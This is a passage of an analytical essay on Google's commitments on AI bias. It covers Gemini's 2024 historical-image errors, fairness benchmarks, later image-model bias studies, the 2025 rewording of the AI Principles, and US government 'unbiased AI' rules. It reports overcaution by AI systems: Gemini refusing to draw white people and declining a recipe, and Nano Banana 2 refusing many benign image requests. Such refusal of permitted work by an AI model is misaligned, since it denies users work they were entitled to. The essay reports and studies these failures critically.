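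The bottom row matters most for judging Google. When a language model first looked up who had been present and added that to the instruction, DALL-E 3 was more accurate than with no diversity phrase. Reasoning without looking up the facts was less reliable. In some cases, the language model's reasoning correctly identified the participants in an event as all men but still included a plan to add women. Accuracy and variety therefore don't have to conflict if the system checks the history.

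### Fairness tests that reward ignoring groups

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) trace Gemini's images of Nazis to a wider habit in the field of counting any difference in how a model treats groups as unfair. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that a model that ignored group differences entirely could get a perfect score on 32 of them.

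Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of them, the right answer distinguishes between groups. For example, an American clothes shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for an applicant's hijab but not for a baseball cap. In the other half, the right answer treats the groups alike. Each model gets one score for how often it distinguishes between groups when it should, and another for how often the distinctions it makes are warranted.

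Google's Gemma 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked as the fairest of ten models on two popular older tests, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1. On the new questions, the same two models rarely scored above 0.75. More capable models were better at avoiding needless distinctions but no better at making the necessary ones. Telling a model to be unbiased usually made it worse. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

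Gemini's pictures fit this diagnosis, since its tuning treated requests for German soldiers in 1943 like requests for football players today. The evidence is indirect, because Wang and colleagues tested ten models on text, and Gemini was not one of them. Still, a company that relied on the standard tests would have had little warning, because most of those tests did not address the difficulty of telling fair biases from unfair ones, which the 2018 principle had acknowledged.

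History is not always as clear as Raghavan's "clearly" suggests. Friedrich and colleagues list the Roman legionary among the figures whose race is determined by context, but Rome recruited soldiers in North Africa and Syria as well as in Italy. A system that looks up the facts would have to handle such cases too.

### Competing explanations

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes a rival chatbot, called Google's programming racist, and many conservatives thought Gemini had behaved as Google intended. Their best argument is that random mistakes should affect every group, but users mostly reported that Gemini left white people out of historical images and refused to draw them.

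The New York Times column added examples from Gemini's text answers. Gemini would argue for being child-free but not for having a large family, and it declined on ethical grounds to give a recipe for foie gras but called cannibalism a gray area. If the images and text share the same slant, the views of the people who tuned the product are a more natural explanation than one bad setting.

However, the fact that Gemini mostly replaced white people is weaker evidence of its makers' intent than it seems. When a generator draws mostly white people by default, any rule that widens the range will mostly replace white people, whatever its makers think of them. Wang and colleagues report that Gemini also made the reverse mistake, recommending Benedict Cumberbatch, a white British actor, to play the last emperor of China. A failure to notice when ethnicity matters would explain that recommendation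 far better than a wish to remove white people from history.

The uneven refusals are harder to explain, because excess caution should have blocked requests for images of Black and white people alike. Raghavan gave no reason why it apparently didn't. But the evidence consists of user reports, and nobody published a count of how often Gemini refused requests for images of each group.

The critics have a strong point about the principle, which named race as a sensitive characteristic without exempting majorities. A product that draws a Black couple on request but refuses to draw a white one treats people unequally by race, even if nobody at Google intended it.

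Mitchell, whom Google had fired in 2021, defended the aim but said Google had prepared poorly. Her method starts by listing who will use a system and for what, including misuse, and then works through the likely errors in each setting. For an image generator, that list would obviously include historical scenes. After the "gorilla" labels of 2015, everyone at the company could imagine the headlines about a generator that drew only white people. She argued that Google foresaw this embarrassment much better than that of inaccurate historical scenes, and so took a "one size fits all" approach instead. She guessed that the staff best able to foresee other uses had too little power.

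No inside evidence supports that guess, and Mitchell had an obvious grievance. But her main point doesn't depend on the guess. Google itself conceded that its tuning missed cases where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, and a tester could have found one by typing a short prompt about the Second World War.

Google's explanation that it made a tuning error also deserves some credit. Engineers can't fully predict how an adjustment will affect millions of prompts, and two faults that appeared together could easily look like a single policy. Raghavan was less convincing when he reminded readers that language models "hallucinate", or make things up, because he had just explained that the historical errors came from Google's own tuning.

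Mitchell and Google mostly agree about what went wrong. Mitchell also explains why nobody caught it, while Raghavan addressed that only by promising "extensive testing" before the feature returned. Mitchell's explanation is the most persuasive of the three for the historical pictures. It is weaker for the refusals, where a slant in the tuning remains a possible cause.

### The split of the review team

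In January 2024, days before Gemini began generating images of people, Wired reported that Google was splitting up Responsible Innovation (RESIN), the team of about 30 people that carried out its AI Principles reviews. According to the Wired passage that OODA Loop quotes, RESIN had carried out more than 500 reviews the year before, including one of Bard, as Gemini was then called. RESIN's founder, Jen Gennai, had suddenly left her role as its leader.

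About 90% of the team moved to trust and safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. A Google spokesperson told Wired that the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. Some employees doubted this, according to a summary by Best of AI.

The timing suggests, but doesn't show, that the split caused the failure. Google must have built and tuned the feature largely before January, while RESIN was still intact. The public record doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the image generator against the AI Principles. If RESIN did, it missed the problem under the old procedure, and keeping the team together might not have helped. If nobody did, Google released a prominent product without the check it had described as its safeguard. Either would be a worse sign about the review system than the reorganization is.

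### Google's image models since 2024

After the pause, tests of Google's models mostly found the original problem of too little variety again. Friedrich and colleagues gave nine image generators 60 short prompts and made 100 images for each prompt. Some prompts, such as "farmer", left gender and race open, while others, such as "pope", fixed one of them. Imagen 3 rarely added people who didn't belong, but it showed far less variety than the open prompts allowed. Stable Diffusion 3.5 did best on both counts when a language model first identified the traits each prompt left open and rewrote the prompt accordingly, which is close to the step Gemini's tuning had lacked.

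In 2025 Google introduced a new family of image models, nicknamed Nano Banana. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 1,600 pictures with the first model, using four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Software classified 95.9% of the people as white and none as Black or Asian. It classified 93.7% as women, a reversal of the old assumption that a generic person is a man. The figure for white people may be somewhat too high, because many of the faces had medium skin tones that the software could have misread.

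*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared pictures from Imagen 4 Fast, a cheaper Google model, with US census data. The researchers generated 100 pictures for each of 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames. The model overrepresented white people by 20% in the occupations. Although the researchers had picked prompts common among each racial group, only 172 of the roughly 15,000 pictures showed someone the software classified as Black. The model underrepresented Black people wherever their census share was above 5%.

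Mucher and colleagues leave open whether a fair image generator should show American lawyers as they are now, about 5% Black, or as they might be in a more equal future. But Imagen 4 Fast showed fewer Black people than either standard would require.

Balestrio tested the model through Google's service for developers, and Raghavan had stressed that the Gemini app is separate from its underlying models. The app may apply tuning that such a test doesn't cover, so the results are not enough to conclude that Google gave up on diversity after 2024.

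Counting faces also misses what the people in a picture are doing. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that Nano Banana Pro, a more capable version that Google had released the month before, almost always produced a white woman surrounded by Black children when given the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa". Such a picture would pass a simple count because it contains more Black people than white people, but it casts the white person as the rescuer.

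Nano Banana 2, a 2026 Google model, had more favorable results. *EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven generators on scenes such as fires and car accidents and measured how far the people shown departed from an even mix. Nano Banana 2 had the lowest overall score, 17.6 against an average of 26.9. Most of its lead came from gender. On skin tone it scored 22.2, close to the average of 24.5.

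Dai and colleagues also gave Nano Banana 2 the lowest stereotype score of the four models they tested, at 3.16 on a scale from 0 to 5. The others scored between 3.22 and 3.49. But Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, and for 44.0% of those in the race category, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed to return one for only 0.3% of requests. The stereotype score covers only the prompts that a model answered, so Google's narrow lead could come from skipping difficult ones.

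Nano Banana 2 refused, three times out of three, a prompt about a bartender "being described after taking a customer's order". Another prompt asked for "Bangladesh's social environment toward women", which is hard to draw, so not every missing picture is a sign of excess caution. The pattern still resembles the second fault that Raghavan described in 2024.

The improvement also depends on format and language. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), Nano Banana 2's bias score was 17.4 percentage points higher for storyboards than for photos, and 27.5 points higher for comics. For photos, it was also 17.4 points higher when the prompts were in Korean rather than English. None of these tests covers Nano Banana 2.1, which Google has since released and describes on its *Nano Banana 2.1* page as its best image model.

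## The February 2025 rewording and what Google promises now

Google rewrote the AI Principles on 4 February 2025, a year after the controversy over Gemini's image generation. It replaced the seven objectives and the list of forbidden applications with three headings and eleven bullet points. The current *AI Principles* mention bias once, in a bullet point under "Responsible development and deployment" that commits Google to "rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards" to reduce unintended or harmful outcomes and "avoid unfair bias".

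This wording still seems to be in force. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published that February, refers to the AI Principles as updated "last year". ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms, recorded the bias clause in a copy from 24 September 2026, though other entries on the site wrongly give the 2018 text as current.

### What changed

| | 2018 principle | 2025 wording |
|---|---|---|
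| Place | Second of seven objectives | End of one of eleven bullet points |
| Length | A heading and three sentences | Three words |
| What to avoid | "Creating or reinforcing" unfair bias; "unjust impacts on people" | "Unfair bias" |
| Commitment | "Seek to avoid" | Use certain methods in order to avoid |
| Groups named | Race, ethnicity, gender, nationality, income, sexual orientation, ability, political or religious belief | None |
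| Difficulty of judging fairness | Acknowledged | Not mentioned |
| Methods named | None | Design, testing, monitoring, safeguards |

Google also changed two passages that are relevant to bias but don't use the word. One was the fourth objective of 2018, which promised opportunities for "feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal". Someone refused a loan by a biased program would want all of these. The new text keeps feedback but drops explanations and appeal.

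The other change gives human rights law a broader role. In 2018 it appeared only in the list of forbidden applications. Google now has a bullet point about keeping its AI in line with what users want, with its duties to society and with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Human rights treaties ban discrimination based on race, sex, religion and political opinion, so the new wording indirectly covers part of the deleted list. ARTICLE 19, which in 2018 had wanted "discrimination" in place of "bias", could count this as a small gain.

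### A weaker promise or a firmer one

The new promise is arguably weaker because it gives employees, customers and critics less specific language to cite. When Google removed the gender labels from Cloud Vision, it could cite a principle that named gender. A team that wants to make a similar change today can cite only the words "avoid unfair bias", and has to argue that they cover the case. Under the 2018 text, conservatives who objected to Gemini's refusals could point to "race", and anyone who suspected a chatbot of political slant could point to "political or religious belief".

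Google's 2018 admission that fairness is hard to judge gave the company an excuse in close cases, but it was also useful because it gave reviewers a reason to ask whose standard they were applying. The 2025 wording reads as though unfair bias were obvious to everyone.

Three arguments support the opposite reading. First, Google no longer says only that it will "seek to" avoid something. Second, it names practices, and an outsider can ask whether a practice took place. Third, by dropping "creating or reinforcing", Google covered systems that merely repeat an existing pattern, which the old heading left out.

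The first of these is weaker than it looks, because the wording commits Google to the methods and gives avoiding unfair bias as their purpose. If Google tests a model thoroughly and releases it with some bias remaining, it can fairly say it kept its promise. The 2018 principle was about "impacts on people", which is harder to satisfy by following a procedure. Closing the gap about repeated patterns is a real improvement on paper, but Google never relied on that gap. It treated the stereotypes that Translate had picked up from the web as a violation.

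The argument based on the practices the new wording names is better. A promise to test and monitor is more definite than a promise to try, but only if people outside Google can find out what it tested and what it found. Otherwise, the new wording is a shorter and vaguer version of the old one.

### Google's reasons and the reaction

In *Responsible AI*, a blog post published the same day, Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis gave reasons for the rewrite. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies, such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization, had published their own frameworks. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should lead, guided by values like "freedom, equality, and respect for human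 rights".

Google did not mention bias or the deleted pledges in the post. The first reason, if anything, supports a fuller bias principle, because a biased model now reaches far more people than it would have in 2018. The second reason is more relevant, because a company's own principles can be brief if outside standards cover fairness in detail. But Google did not tie the bias clause to any particular standard, so readers can't use one to look up what "unfair" means.

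Most of the criticism concerned weapons and surveillance. Wired and the Washington Post both mentioned the end of Google's pledges on these in their headlines. On 19 February, three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, sent Pichai seven questions, the first four of which were about the deleted pledges (Office of Senator Markey, 2025).

In their sixth question, which was about bias, the senators quoted the new clause and asked how Google planned to uphold it, including "a detailed description of the testing and monitoring Google intends to implement". They wrote that Google "will" employ these methods, a word missing from Google's bullet point, so they took the line as a promise and not just a description of current practice. Their question also addressed the one way in which the new wording might be firmer than the old. They asked for answers by 7 March.

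### What Google's progress reports cover

Google has published a report on its responsible AI work nearly every year since 2019, and these reports are an obvious place to look for evidence of the testing the clause describes.

Fairness featured prominently in the early reports. By mid-2019, more than 10,000 employees had taken training on unfair bias in machine learning, according to Google, and the first table of technical work in that year's report was about fairness. It included the What-If Tool, which lets a developer apply different fairness constraints to a model and compare the results. Unfair bias also came up in all three project reviews that Google described. For instance, when researchers wanted to publish a method for imitating voices from small samples, the reviewers considered whether it would work better for some accents, ages or genders than for others.

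As with Face Match, Google mostly reported activity rather than results in its 2020 report. It introduced Fairness Indicators, a set of tools that check a model against a chosen measure, such as whether it produces more false positives (the wrongful refusals in the lending example) for one group. Two dozen of Google's product pipelines, including YouTube's, were using the tools. Another tool, ML Fairness Gym, simulated the long-term effects of automated decisions on a population.

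Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), which accompanied the rewrite, describes the company's general approach to bias in one sentence, which says that Google prioritizes "neutral and inclusive design principles, with a goal of minimizing unfair bias". Elsewhere, the report summarizes Google's testing as "safety, privacy, and security benchmarks".

A case study of the Gemma models adds two bias tests, WinoBias and BBQ. WinoBias checks whether a model relies on stereotypes to work out whom a pronoun refers to, for example by assuming that "she" is the secretary, not the manager. BBQ includes questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, to see whether the model answers with a stereotype. Google gave no scores for either test, saying only that Gemma's results were "within acceptable thresholds" under internal policies. That assurance is of little use to readers, since Rickman's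 study of care records found that a Gemma model still described women's needs more vaguely than men's.

The same report shows how Google's model cards have changed. A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for and how well it works. Google researchers, including Mitchell and Gebru, proposed the format in 2019. Under their template, developers would name the relevant demographic groups and report results for each group and for combinations of groups, such as older women, so the card would be largely a report on bias. Google wrote in 2025 that it had adapted its cards to generative AI, and that they now cover a model's intended use, limitations, risks, and ethical and safety considerations. That list doesn't include results by group, which are harder to produce for a chatbot than for a face detector because a chatbot has no single error rate to break down.

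The body text of Google's February 2026 report no longer mentions "bias" or "fairness", and it uses "equity" only once, in a passage about eye screening for Aboriginal communities in Australia. Google wrote instead about AI agents that act on a user's behalf, attacks that hide instructions in web pages, and severe risks such as cyberattacks. Its testers carried out more than 350 exercises in 2025 to provoke bad behavior from its models, and Google named child safety and content safety as the key risk areas.

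The omission doesn't prove that Google stopped testing for bias. The report is only 16 pages long, and much of it covers achievements like flood forecasting, so Google may have left out bias to explain newer dangers while still working on it. There is some direct evidence that this work continued. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* records that specialized teams, independent of the developers, evaluated the image model for "representation". Google also writes that the AI Principles guide expert reviews of its products before launch.

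But the omission matters more under the 2025 wording than it would have under the old one. Outsiders can test a product's results themselves, as Rickman and others have done, but they can learn about Google's internal testing only if Google describes it. The report does show that Google left bias out when it chose what to tell the public about responsible AI that year.

### The government's meaning of "unbiased"

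While discussion of bias was disappearing from Google's reports, the US government started asking its suppliers for "unbiased" AI, though it meant something different by the word. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), President Trump's executive order of 23 July, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first is truth-seeking, which includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, under which developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

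The order's first example is a model that "changed the race or sex of historical figures" when users asked for pictures of Vikings, America's founders or the Pope. It doesn't name Google, but the description fits the Gemini pictures of 2024.

The order and the 2018 principle agree about those pictures. Both also count unequal treatment by race as wrong, which covers Gemini's uneven refusals. But the 2018 principle also covered unintended bias, such as bias a system picks up from its data, while the neutrality rule covers only what developers put in deliberately. A model that learned from the web to describe women's illnesses vaguely would not violate that rule, though it might fall short on truth-seeking if the vagueness made an answer inaccurate.

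They also differ over remedies. The order lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the harms of diversity programs, along with the use of concepts such as unconscious bias. Read literally, this makes diversity tuning suspect even for a prompt like "lawyer", where showing a range of people would be accurate. The exception for judgments that users can readily see may soften this, since suppliers can comply by disclosing their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's request. A disclosed instruction to vary the people in a picture would be easier to defend than the hidden one that many suspected in Gemini.

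The order's best point is that users deserve to know when a developer has adjusted a model's answers. It is weaker in assuming that a model is neutral until someone adjusts it, since skewed training images alone could explain why Imagen 4 Fast drew so few Black people.

Agencies learned how to apply the order on 11 December 2025 from the White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), they must ask every supplier of a language model for four things:

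- a policy on acceptable use
- a model card or similar summary
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles

An agency may ask for more, including the supplier's own bias test results and methods, if it thinks the intended use requires it. National security systems are exempt. Agencies decide whether to apply the rules to image generators, which is odd because the order opens with an example involving one.

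These rules matter to Google because it sells to the government. In August 2025 it agreed to supply federal agencies with "Gemini for Government", a package of its AI tools (General Services Administration [GSA], 2025; Dahut, 2025). New orders for language models must now include the bias terms. Agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend.

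Google already does most of what the minimum requires. It publishes use policies, model cards and help pages, and its apps collect feedback from users. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticized OMB for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for the weak scrutiny of existing contracts. But if a supplier refuses to correct a violation, an agency can end the contract, and the order requires the supplier to pay for removing the system. Google's AI Principles have never carried a comparable penalty.

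Google dropped its explanation of unfair bias more than five months before Trump signed the order, so it wasn't complying with the order. It may have anticipated the political shift, but nothing in the post by Manyika and Hassabis supports that. The shorter text suits a company with customers on both sides of the argument, because a Google team can cite "avoid unfair bias" as a reason either to correct a racial skew in its pictures or to remove that correction.

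### Political even-handedness

Political belief is the only characteristic on the deleted list that the government's rules clearly address. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Google's rival Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tested how Gemini and five other models handle it. Anthropic gave the models thousands of prompts, in pairs that approached a political topic from opposing sides. A Claude model then graded whether both sides got equally thorough and engaged answers. This test could catch the kind of imbalance that The New York Times column had complained of in Gemini's text answers in 2024.

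Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with 97% of its pairs rated even-handed. xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, according to Fortune (2025).

Anthropic graded its competitors with its own model, which is a reason for suspicion, but it had no obvious reason to favor Google, and it placed Gemini above Claude. It also had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite answer that hadn't done what the user asked. This casts some doubt on how far Llama trailed the other models, but much less on Gemini's score. The gaps between the top models are too small to matter much.

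The test measures even-handedness rather than accuracy, so a model that argued equally well for a true claim and a false one could get a perfect score and still fail the government's truth-seeking principle. OMB nevertheless has this kind of test in mind, since its example of a bias evaluation is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". Rickman used the same technique on care records, with gender in place of politics, and a Google model did worst of the four. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is therefore weak evidence of how it treats women or ethnic minorities, and Google has replaced that model several times since.
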